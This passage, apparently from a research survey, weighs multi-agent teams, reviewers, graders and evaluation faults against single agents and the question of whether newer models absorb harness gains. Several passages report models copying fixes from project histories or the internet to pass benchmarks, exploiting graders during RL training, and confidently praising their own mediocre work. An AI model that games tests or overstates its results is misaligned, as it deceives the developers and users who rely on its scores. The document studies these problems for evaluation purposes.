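If harnesses still help most on long tasks, dividing the work among several agents might help there too, because each agent gets a part it can manage. But a team nearly always uses more tokens than a single agent, so when a team scores higher, the extra tokens may be the reason. One agent given the same number of tokens might have done as well.

### Three common arrangements

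In the simplest arrangement, several agents attempt the same task separately and a program takes a vote on their answers. This is repeated sampling with whole agents instead of single answers. The agents can run at once, but a vote only corrects mistakes that most of them avoid. In a variant called debate, the agents also read each other's answers and revise their own, which can spread a mistake as well as correct it.

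A lead agent can divide a task among subagents and combine their reports. The subagents can work in parallel, and each starts with an empty context window, so material from the other parts of the task doesn't distract it. But the lead sees only what the subagents report. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as about 2m tokens of usage, because one agent writes it and another reads it. A lead with a context window of W tokens can read at most W/m messages. A 200,000-token window could hold one 2,000-token report from each of 100 subagents, but this would leave no room for the lead's own reasoning.

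In the third arrangement, the agents have different roles. A planner writes a plan, a worker carries it out and a reviewer checks the result. The reviewer has not seen the worker's reasoning, so it may notice a mistake the worker would overlook. But a bad plan misleads the worker, and a bad review can spoil good work.

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both kinds of loss. In a coding team, other agents raised so many unnecessary edge cases that the coder failed the task. In a mathematics team, one agent found the right answer, 55, but the agent that summarised the round reported only that the answers were inconsistent. In the next round, the agent that had been right changed its answer to 28.

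### Ten steps and a reviewer

Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the agent completes the job about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

A reviewer could check each step before the next one begins. If it catches half the errors and never objects to correct work, and the worker fixes every error it catches, each step is right 97.5% of the time. The team then completes all ten steps with probability 0.975^10, or about 78%. A newer model that makes half as many errors would reach the same 78% without a reviewer.

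| Model | Ten steps, alone | Ten steps, with reviewer | Forty steps, alone | Forty steps, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older (95% per step) | 60% | 78% | 13% | 36% |
| Newer (97.5% per step) | 78% | 88% | 36% | 60% |

The newer model working alone matches the older model with a reviewer on both jobs, but it still benefits from a reviewer. On the ten-step job, a reviewer adds about 18 points to the older model and 10.5 to the newer one, although it removes a slightly larger share of the newer model's failures (47%, compared with 44%). On the forty-step job, a reviewer adds about 24 points to either model.

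Real reviewers also raise false alarms. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives when feedback does more harm than good. If feedback turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability a, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability b, an agent with accuracy p changes by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative once p exceeds a / (a + b). Suppose the reviewer still fixes half the errors but spoils 2% of the correct steps. The limit is then about 96%. On the ten-step job, the reviewer raises the older model's success rate from 60% to 64% but lowers the newer model's from 78% to 72%. A reviewer that doesn't improve along with the worker can therefore go from useful to harmful, and no change of units would remove that decline.

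### Tasks that gained and tasks that lost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most teams had three working agents. In the "independent" teams, a program joined the agents' answers without a vote. The others used a lead agent, debate, or a hybrid of the two. The table shows average scores across models.

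| Benchmark | One agent | Lead agent with subagents | Highest reported team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (lead agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across web pages) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (debate) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (debate) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
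| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One subagent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, while a single agent had to do these in turn and covered less. PlanCraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although neither job needed its own agent, and used up its budget on messages.

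Kim and colleagues describe the token budgets as equal, but their results suggest that teams with a lead agent used about three times as many tokens as single agents. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the two succeeded about equally often (46.3% for teams and 46.6% for single agents), but the teams had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Some of the gain on Finance Agent may therefore come from extra compute, while the losses on PlanCraft occurred despite it.

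Kim and colleagues conclude from a regression on all 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They report that this rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The journal version, published in July 2026, is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

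The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than the title suggests. The claim is tested by a term that measures whether extra agents help less where single agents score higher. This term was significant in the simplest analysis (p = 0.004), but only suggestive after a correction for testing many terms at once, and not significant in a separate analysis that allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark. The result that survived both checks is that systems score higher on tasks where single agents score higher, which does not measure the value of adding agents.

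The effect of the threshold is also hard to separate from the effect of task type. Only Finance Agent showed a large gain and only PlanCraft showed a very large loss, and the two differ both in how often a single agent succeeds and in how easily the work can be split up. A single-agent score of 45% is at most a rough warning sign, and whether parts of the task can be done separately seems a better guide to whether adding agents will help.

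### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Many earlier studies compared a team with one attempt by one agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* re-examines nine studies using tougher baselines. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single attempt and the study also reported a baseline with several samples. The team lost its lead against that baseline in 53 of them. On average, teams scored 5.1 points below baselines with several samples and 1.2 points below baselines with a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so these averages don't describe teams in general. They also include some of Kim and colleagues' results, so they are not fully independent evidence.

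One of the nine, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), held the number of reasoning tokens equal and found that one agent matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, the teams trailed by an average of 0.7 points, a smaller difference than the title suggests. Tran and Kiela's explanation is that a message can lose information from its sender's context but can't add any. This is true in theory, but an agent with a very full context may not use all of it well, and then a shorter report could help.

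*PACE* also includes a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Five copies debated knowledge questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate samples scored 58.1% using 13,982 tokens per question. The 1.4-point difference in scores is within the noise. All five agents agreed on a wrong answer at the end of the debate 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.4% for five separate samples.

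In a second test, each agent saw only part of the evidence, so the agents had information to share. Debate scored 18.2%, and a vote with almost the same token budget scored 1.0%. Both were below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, while one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% using 777 tokens. This result is a strong reason not to divide evidence that fits in one context window, at least with a model this weak.

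Results with newer models are similar. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent open models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6, on programming, chess and mathematics, with the same budget for improving each method's prompts. Debate between two agents, with a judge, used about three times as many tokens as a single call but did not significantly beat it on any of the three benchmarks. Making three attempts and using a fourth call to choose among them did better, adding 2.0 to 4.2 points on average.

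Well-designed teams can do much better than this. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested six systems that design teams automatically, and found that these systems mostly did worse than a vote among five samples, at up to ten times the cost. They then wrote problems meant to suit a team. Each problem gives a month of share prices and several investors' trades, and the task is to work out who reached a profit target first or last. Their hand-designed team used one agent to interpret the question and others to find the prices and do the calculations for each investor. With GPT-5, the team scored 96.5% and the five-sample vote 57.0%, for about the same cost.

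That is the clearest gain at a matched cost in any of these studies, but using multiple agents may not be the main cause. Ordinary Python code assigned the work and compared the results, so a model couldn't make mistakes in either step. A single agent in a harness with the same code might have gained much of the 39.5 points, but Jwalapuram and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Stronger models and the gain from teamwork

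Gao and colleagues argue that teams of agents lose their advantage as models improve. They repeated published experiments on three teams built on ChatGPT, using Gemini 2.0 Flash instead.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT, one agent to team | Failures removed | Gemini 2.0 Flash, one agent to team | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 67.0% to 87.7% | 63% | 90.2% to 93.2% | 31% |
| MBPP (coding) | 52.2% to 68.2% | 33% | 79.6% to 80.8% | 6% |
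| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77% to 85% | 35% | 93.8% to 94.6% | 13% |

The share of failures removed also fell, so a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the decline. However, the older figures come from the papers that introduced the teams. The developers probably tuned the teams for the models of the time, and they had an incentive to report good results.

Gao and colleagues' own comparison of two Gemini generations avoids this problem and suggests the opposite. When they moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, both the single agent and the team solved more tasks, but the number solved only by the team and the number solved only by the single agent hardly changed. A team's uplift is the difference between those two numbers, so it can't have changed much either. Teams also kept a consistent lead on AIME, the hardest mathematics benchmark in the study, though they read 220 times as many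 tokens as the single agent and wrote 11 times as many.

Discussion can't add anything when all the agents agree at once, and agents built on better models do so more often. This is one reason to expect the value of discussion to shrink as models improve. In DyLAN, one of the automatic systems that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested, the agents agreed unanimously and immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5.

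On the share-price problems, though, the hand-designed team helped the strongest model most. It removed 92% of GPT-5's failures and 14% of gpt-oss-120b's. It didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making retrieval and arithmetic errors whatever the arrangement. Hu and colleagues proposed a similar pattern for harnesses, where a weak model can't make use of a complex one. The study that tested the hand-designed team also has a clear case of overtaking, in which GPT-5 with a simple vote reliably beat the best teams of GPT-4o agents while using less than half the tokens.

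Kim and colleagues later ran three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | One agent | Debate | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48% |

Debate added an average of 7.7 points to these models, compared with 2.9 for the older ones. With 100 tasks per model, the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that newer models gain less. Of the three, the model with the best single-agent score gained the least, as the 45% rule predicts.

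Leins and colleagues' results show that the choice of baseline can create an apparent trend. On programming problems, choosing among three attempts lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.0 points and raised GLM 4.7 Flash's by 18.0, compared with a single call. But the prompt for that single call had been optimised on DeepSeek. It raised DeepSeek's score by 10.0 points over a plain prompt and lowered GLM's by 10.5. Measured from the plain prompt, the gains from choosing among three attempts are similar, at 6.0 points for DeepSeek and 7.5 for GLM.

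### Subagents with a specific job

Hu and colleagues tested two sets of subagents on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program from scratch. One set followed the usual stages of software development, with subagents for requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair. The other covered three jobs chosen for this kind of task: studying how the original program behaves, comparing its output with the new version's, and checking the work before submission. Each subagent started with a fresh history, worked in the same folder as the main agent and returned a structured report.

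The task-specific subagents added 5.91 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 4.46 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For Qwen, this was the largest gain from any single component in the study. The general-purpose subagents lowered both models' scores.

| Change from a single agent | Task-specific, Qwen | Task-specific, DeepSeek | General-purpose, Qwen | General-purpose, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | +116% | +73% | +51% | +83% |
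| Tokens read | +7% | −10% | +10% | +52% |
| Tokens written | +54% | +30% | +45% | +59% |

The task-specific subagents hardly changed the total token budget, because agents read far more tokens than they write on these tasks. Extra compute is therefore unlikely to explain their gain. The gain more likely came from their instructions, which told the system to study the original program and compare outputs on ProgramBench. Hu and colleagues did not give the same instructions to a single agent, so the benefit of separate agents remains uncertain. Both models were also among the strongest in the study, so it is unclear whether weaker ones would gain more or less.

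### Teams of dozens or hundreds

Developers already run much larger teams on long projects. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, summarises several examples. Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm divides a task among up to 100 subagents with the model Kimi K2.5 and up to 300 with K2.6. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran sixteen agents in parallel, with a shared task list and locks to stop two agents from taking the same task. Running more agents stopped helping when they all hit the same large bug, which they could not split up among themselves.

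Adding agents helps less as these teams grow. According to *Avalon-M1*, Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that token costs rise in proportion to the number of agents, while returns diminish beyond a handful. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the size of teams that build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams. In Kim and colleagues' tests of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and debate among copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

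Better training might raise these limits. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Moonshot's PARL method the clearest public example it found of training a model to orchestrate. If general models learn when to divide a task and what to tell each subagent, part of this add-on will move into the weights, as summary writing did with Composer 2.

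*Avalon-M1*'s summary doesn't mention any test of these large teams against a single agent with the same compute. Without such a test, a finished project shows that a team can do the work, but not that dividing it among agents improved the result. Dividing the work may still have saved time, which comparisons at equal token budgets don't measure. If sixteen agents finish in a week what would take one agent three months, a developer may well prefer the team even if its work is no better.

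## Tests, graders and other evaluation tools

Any estimate of uplift, such as a comparison between a team of agents and a single agent, requires a test that scores both systems fairly. Better evaluation tools can make a system better at its task by guiding the model while it works or by supplying the reward in training. They can also raise scores without improving the system, by revealing ability that a poor test hid.

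### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a test and the score it could reach with better prompts, tools, software or a larger budget. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple harness with a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public agent known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

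Someone measuring what the model can do would call those 29 points an elicitation gap, while someone using the model to fix bugs would call them a harness gain. Adding the two together counts the same improvement twice.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that in January 2026 models would score 54% with simple harnesses and 87% with the best ones, a slightly wider gap of 33 points. The actual gap seems to have narrowed. Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, scored 65% in the simple harness mini-SWE-agent, while the best score from any agent was about 81% in February 2026. The forecast used a different simple harness, and faulty tasks may have held down the top score, but the result fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the advantage of elaborate harnesses on SWE-bench has narrowed. On the harder GAIA questions, however, Starace found that the difference between harnesses was largest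 for the most capable Claude model.

Published research can also understate what current AI can do because much of it tests old or cheap models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They could compare the tested model with the best one available at the time for 12,668 of these papers, using Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

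The true gap at the time of testing may be smaller. Most of the papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that do give one, the median gap was 3.52 points, though researchers who report the date may also choose their models more carefully. Better elicitation would not close most of this gap, because it comes largely from the choice of model. But settings matter too, and only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models report whether reasoning was on or off. Readers of the others can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or its reasoning setting.

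### Faults in the test

An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness under six settings for memory and processing power. It scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

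Raising resources to three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because the agent could now install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. This part of the gain is more than better measurement, since a customer who gives the agent a bigger machine will also get more tasks done.

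The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. Reruns of the same setup add further variation.

Some tests also mark correct work as wrong. OpenAI audited two popular coding benchmarks and found many faulty tasks in both.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
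|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Tasks they judged faulty | About 82 | 249 |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | At least 34% |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a task whose tests look for a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails. If no agent could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

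Some models pass such tasks, apparently because they saw the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the description for certain tasks. A model that has memorized a fix needs little help from a harness, so memorization may explain part of the apparent decline in what harnesses add to newer models on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit doesn't show how much of the decline it explains.

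Faulty tests can also accept bad work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, yet the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If both the 30% and 80.3% figures are right, the best models must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. One likely reason is that some tests check only part of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass.

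### Feedback during the task

A test starts to improve the work when a developer, or the model itself in the middle of a task, can act on its result. Anthropic, for example, at first improved Claude Code using feedback from employees and users, then added tests for habits such as wordiness and over-engineering to help guide the changes.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of such feedback by comparing runs with and without it in their experiment with large token budgets. On HealthBench, the feedback was a partial score. The table shows how many points the models gained over their first submission by resubmitting. The last column shows how the effect of feedback on eventual success changed from the oldest model to the newest.

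| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Change in effect, in log-odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | −0.16 (−0.43 to 0.12) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | −0.18 (−0.32 to −0.03) |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 0.05 (−0.18 to 0.27) |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 0.21 (−0.05 to 0.47) |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 0.52 (−0.05 to 1.09) |

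Feedback significantly raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer. With feedback, the model learned when that answer was wrong and kept looking. Some of the gain may come from elimination rather than better reasoning, because a model that learns which answers are wrong can work through the plausible ones. McFadyen and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions, where elimination would have been easiest.

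On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the first three or four submissions brought 90% of the gain from resubmitting. Reaching 90% took 12 or 13 submissions on Humanity's Last Exam, and on TerminalBench it took 5 with feedback and 14 without. But among the runs that eventually succeeded, feedback did not reliably reduce the number of submissions before the first correct answer.

The comparison probably understates how much perfect feedback helps a user, because even a run without feedback counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A user who needs one answer would also benefit from knowing which submission to keep.

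But perfect feedback is rarely available in real work. Programmers can run tests and mathematicians can use proof checkers, though OpenAI's audits show that tests can be unreliable. On questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, anyone who could reliably reject wrong answers would usually already know the right one. The experiment's largest gain therefore came from this kind of task, where such feedback is hardest to get.

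The results give little support to the idea that newer models benefit less from feedback. Only SWE-Bench Pro shows a clear decline, and with five benchmarks, there is about a 23% chance that at least one would show a significant change even if the benefit had stayed the same. Many of SWE-Bench Pro's tests are also faulty, so some of the "perfect" feedback there was wrong. Newer models seemed to benefit more on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but those results could also be due to chance.

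### When a model can check its own work

There is still a good argument that outside graders will add less as models improve. A model that fixes its own mistakes leaves fewer for a grader to find, and those that remain may be the hardest to spot.

An engineer at Anthropic described something like this in March 2026, after building web applications with a planner, a coding agent and a separate evaluator. The evaluator clicked through each application as a user would, checked it against an agreed list of requirements and sent back a report. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator found significant problems throughout the work. With Opus 4.6, the coding agent could handle many of the same tasks alone, and the evaluator became an unnecessary expense for those tasks.

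The evaluator still helped on harder parts of a project. When Opus 4.6 built a music program in a run that took about four hours and cost $124, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. This evidence is one engineer's judgement from a few projects, without scores, and the evaluator's job had also changed from checking every stage to checking at the end. But it suggests that the same grader can lose its value on familiar tasks and keep it on tasks at the edge of what the model can do.

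Models are also poor judges of their own work. In the same project, agents confidently praised their own mediocre results. At first, even the separate evaluator, also Claude, found real problems and then approved the work anyway. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable. Still, making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the coding agent critical of its own work.

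Better judgement can't replace missing information, either. Zhang and colleagues argue that no model upgrade makes up for a harness that gives the model no feedback about its actions. They limit their argument to long, multi-step tasks, and it is most convincing where the model can't observe the result. Claude can't hear, for example, so neither the coding agent nor the evaluator could tell whether the music sounded good. A second opinion from the same model seems more likely to become redundant than a test run, a measurement or a customer's complaint.

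### Harder tasks and weaker graders

As models take on harder tasks, checking the results takes more work. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. They still missed many faults, and a later audit used at least six engineers per problem. OpenAI says that models now make such faults easier to find, which should reduce the work. However, its reviewing agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 SWE-Bench Pro tasks to be broken, while engineers judged 249 broken. The largest disagreement was about tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents were most likely to miss faults that let incorrect solutions pass.

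A simple calculation shows why such faults matter more on hard tasks. Suppose a system keeps trying until a grader accepts an answer. Each attempt is right with probability p, and the grader accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The accepted answer is then right with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)f].

| Success rate of one attempt | Accepted answer is right, if the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepted answer is right, if it accepts 50% |
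|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 4% |
| 20% | 83% | 33% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% |

With the stricter grader, the uplift rises from 27 points to 63 as the model's accuracy improves from 2% to 20%, then falls to 9 points at 90%. With the weaker grader, it never exceeds about 17 points. If a newer model's mistakes are harder to detect, the whole system can get worse. For example, if a model's accuracy improves from 20% to 50% but the grader now accepts half of its wrong answers instead of 5%, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 83% to 67%.

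Models can also pass a test without doing the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes two defences against this: blocking network access and deleting all project history dated after the original bug report.

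How often models do this depends heavily on how much opportunity they have. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents with internet access often downloaded the real fix. Anthropic found a much smaller problem when it rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. An improved check flagged 11 more questions that a team of agents had answered in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the team still answered 8 correctly, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. These cases involve different models, tasks and safeguards, so they don't show whether more capable models exploit tests more often.

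Exploits do more lasting damage when the grader supplies the reward in training. Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly in 2% of its attempts and exploits the grader in another 1%. A third of the rewarded attempts are exploits, and training makes them more common on later tasks too. A test that wrongly rejects good work discourages correct solutions. Developers can repair a reward when they notice the problem, as Cursor did with Composer 2, but they have to keep watching for new exploits.

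This also limits how far the chess results of Shen and colleagues apply to practical work. Better pretrained models gained more from RL in chess, but the researchers could check every move exactly. Where a grader is easier to fool, a better model may gain more skill from the same reward, or it may just find ways to fool the grader sooner.

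## The argument that better models absorb the gains

Anthropic's engineer stopped needing an evaluator for routine tasks because Claude had become better at catching its own mistakes. Many people who build agents expect most add-ons to go the same way. Absorption means that a newer general model does unaided what earlier models needed an add-on to do. The argument that it will remove most peripheral gains has four premises:

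- An add-on makes up for a particular weakness in the model.
- Later general models lose that weakness.
- An add-on with no weakness to correct adds little.
- New models arrive soon enough for this to matter to people who build add-ons or make forecasts.

If all four are true, uplift shrinks from one generation of models to the next. Overtaking requires much weaker conditions, and much of the evidence people offer for absorption shows only overtaking.

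### From chess programs to agent harnesses

The argument usually starts from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern, as did Go about 20 years after chess. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first, but its benefit then levels off and it can hold back further progress.

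In May 2026 Han Lee applied the lesson to agents in the blog post *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, predicting that almost all of today's harness code will "dissolve into the next generation of models". Developers built elaborate retrieval systems in 2023 because models could read only short texts, and fixed workflows in 2024 because models could not call tools reliably. Lee's best example is a research agent by the developer Lance Martin. Its first version divided each report into sections for parallel workers to write. Martin later rebuilt it for models that could call tools but kept the parallel writing, which had become unnecessary and made the reports worse because the sections did not fit together. The reports improved when he moved all the writing into one final step.

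McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes a repeating cycle in which developers train a model inside a harness, the model takes over some of the harness's work, and engineers delete the code that did it. According to McAteer, Anthropic recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions that the harness sends to the model. This shows that Anthropic's engineers thought those instructions were unnecessary, but McAteer gives no scores from before and after the deletion.

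Sutton's essay supports only part of this argument. It identifies two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search. Repeated sampling and tree search are forms of search, so they should remain useful. The essay criticizes building human knowledge into the system, such as a fixed sequence of steps or a list of tips. Most harnesses contain some search and some built-in knowledge. Sutton's examples also took decades to unfold, so they are weak evidence about whether a harness written this year will be obsolete by next year.

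### A prompting method that a reasoning model overtook

Medprompt, a method that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, raised GPT-4's scores on medical exams without changing its weights. It looked up similar questions with worked answers and put them in the prompt, had the model reason step by step, and took a majority vote over several runs, shuffling the answer options each time. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with Medprompt against o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams.

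| System | MedQA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five worked examples | 81.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | 90.2% |
| o1-preview, question only | 96.0% |

o1-preview overtook GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, and memorised answers probably don't explain this, because o1-preview also led by 98.2% to 92.7% on a Japanese medical exam held after its training data ended. But GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt was still 2 points ahead on one set of questions about clinical knowledge.

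Nori and colleagues also tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. The worked examples now lowered accuracy on average. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly, and voting improved the score on every benchmark. Prompts to reason step by step had become unnecessary because OpenAI had already used RL to train o1-preview to do so, and the company advised against them.

The three parts of the add-on fared differently, which fits Sutton's distinction fairly well. Voting, which uses more computation, kept some of its value, while the hand-built examples became a hindrance. Training built the step-by-step reasoning into the weights, but the model still has to write the reasoning tokens, and the user still pays for them.

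### Training on what the harness produced

A model can learn what an add-on did in two main ways. A developer can run a model with the add-on, keep the successful transcripts and train a model to produce similar work without it. Or the developer can run RL inside the harness, so that rewards reinforce good use of the harness's features. Composer 2 learned to summarise its own history this way. McAteer gives a similar example from OpenAI, which introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows by compressing its history.

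In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tested the transcript method on planning. They collected 576 successful transcripts in which GLM-4.7, running in Claude Code, planned a bug fix and then carried it out. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, either on the planning alone or on both the planning and the execution. They tested each version in Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, with and without a separate planning step.

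| Training | Without a plan | With its own plan | Gain from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 48.2% | 5.4 points |
| Planning transcripts | 53.8% | 53.2% | −0.6 points |
| Planning and execution transcripts | 52.8% | 55.8% | 3.0 points |

After training on planning transcripts, the model did better without a plan than the original had done with one, and a separate planning step no longer helped. These results show both overtaking and shrinking uplift, as the absorption argument predicts. But some of the 11-point gain may come from imitating how a stronger model fixes bugs. GLM-4.7 was the strongest open model available when Thangarajah and colleagues collected the transcripts, and they trained no comparison model on transcripts without planning. The fall from 5.4 to 3.0 points in the last row is also well within the variation between reruns.

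The gains were smaller in harnesses that the model had not seen in training. Training on planning and execution transcripts raised its score without a plan by 10 points in Claude Code, but by only 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent. The gain from writing a plan rose slightly in those two harnesses, from 1.4 to 1.8 points in OpenCode and from 1.8 to 3.2 in mini-SWE-agent. These differences are small, but they suggest that the model had learned partly how to plan and partly how to work in Claude Code.

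### Skills that depend on one harness

Thangarajah and colleagues first tested four open models that other developers had tuned for coding. One scored 49.7% in OpenHands but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a gap of 29 points. The scores of the model it was tuned from varied by less than 14 points across the same four harnesses. The researchers concluded that tuning had tied the models to the conventions of their training harness.

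Percentage points exaggerate the contrast, because the untuned models started with low scores and had fewer points to lose. In log-odds, the tuned model's 29-point loss is 1.35, nearly twice its untuned parent's loss between the same two harnesses (0.73). But another untuned model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 29.0% to 8.0%, a larger loss of 1.55. Outside OpenHands, the tuned models beat their untuned parents in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in the twelfth the harness could not read the tuned model's tool calls. Most of the skill seems to have carried over to other harnesses in a weaker form.

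Training with a harness can even make a model more dependent on one. *JoMoHa* (2026) describes a system that alternately trains a model and its harness on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Without the learned harness, the model's success rate fell from 82.5% in an earlier version to 48.0% in a later one. The later version also worked poorly with the old harness. It finished one task in 14 turns on its own but reached the 50-turn limit with the old harness, which did not register a step the model had completed.

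The fit between model and harness may matter less for large general models. Lee argues that a model works best in its maker's harness because training shaped it to that interface, but Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as well in three general harnesses as in DeepSeek's own. It passed between 19 and 23 of the 45 hardest bug-fixing tasks in the general harnesses and 21 in DeepSeek's. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that a simple single-agent harness matched or exceeded the developers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases on four coding benchmarks. The harness still needed some fitting, since its designers adapted the tools to each model family's habits.

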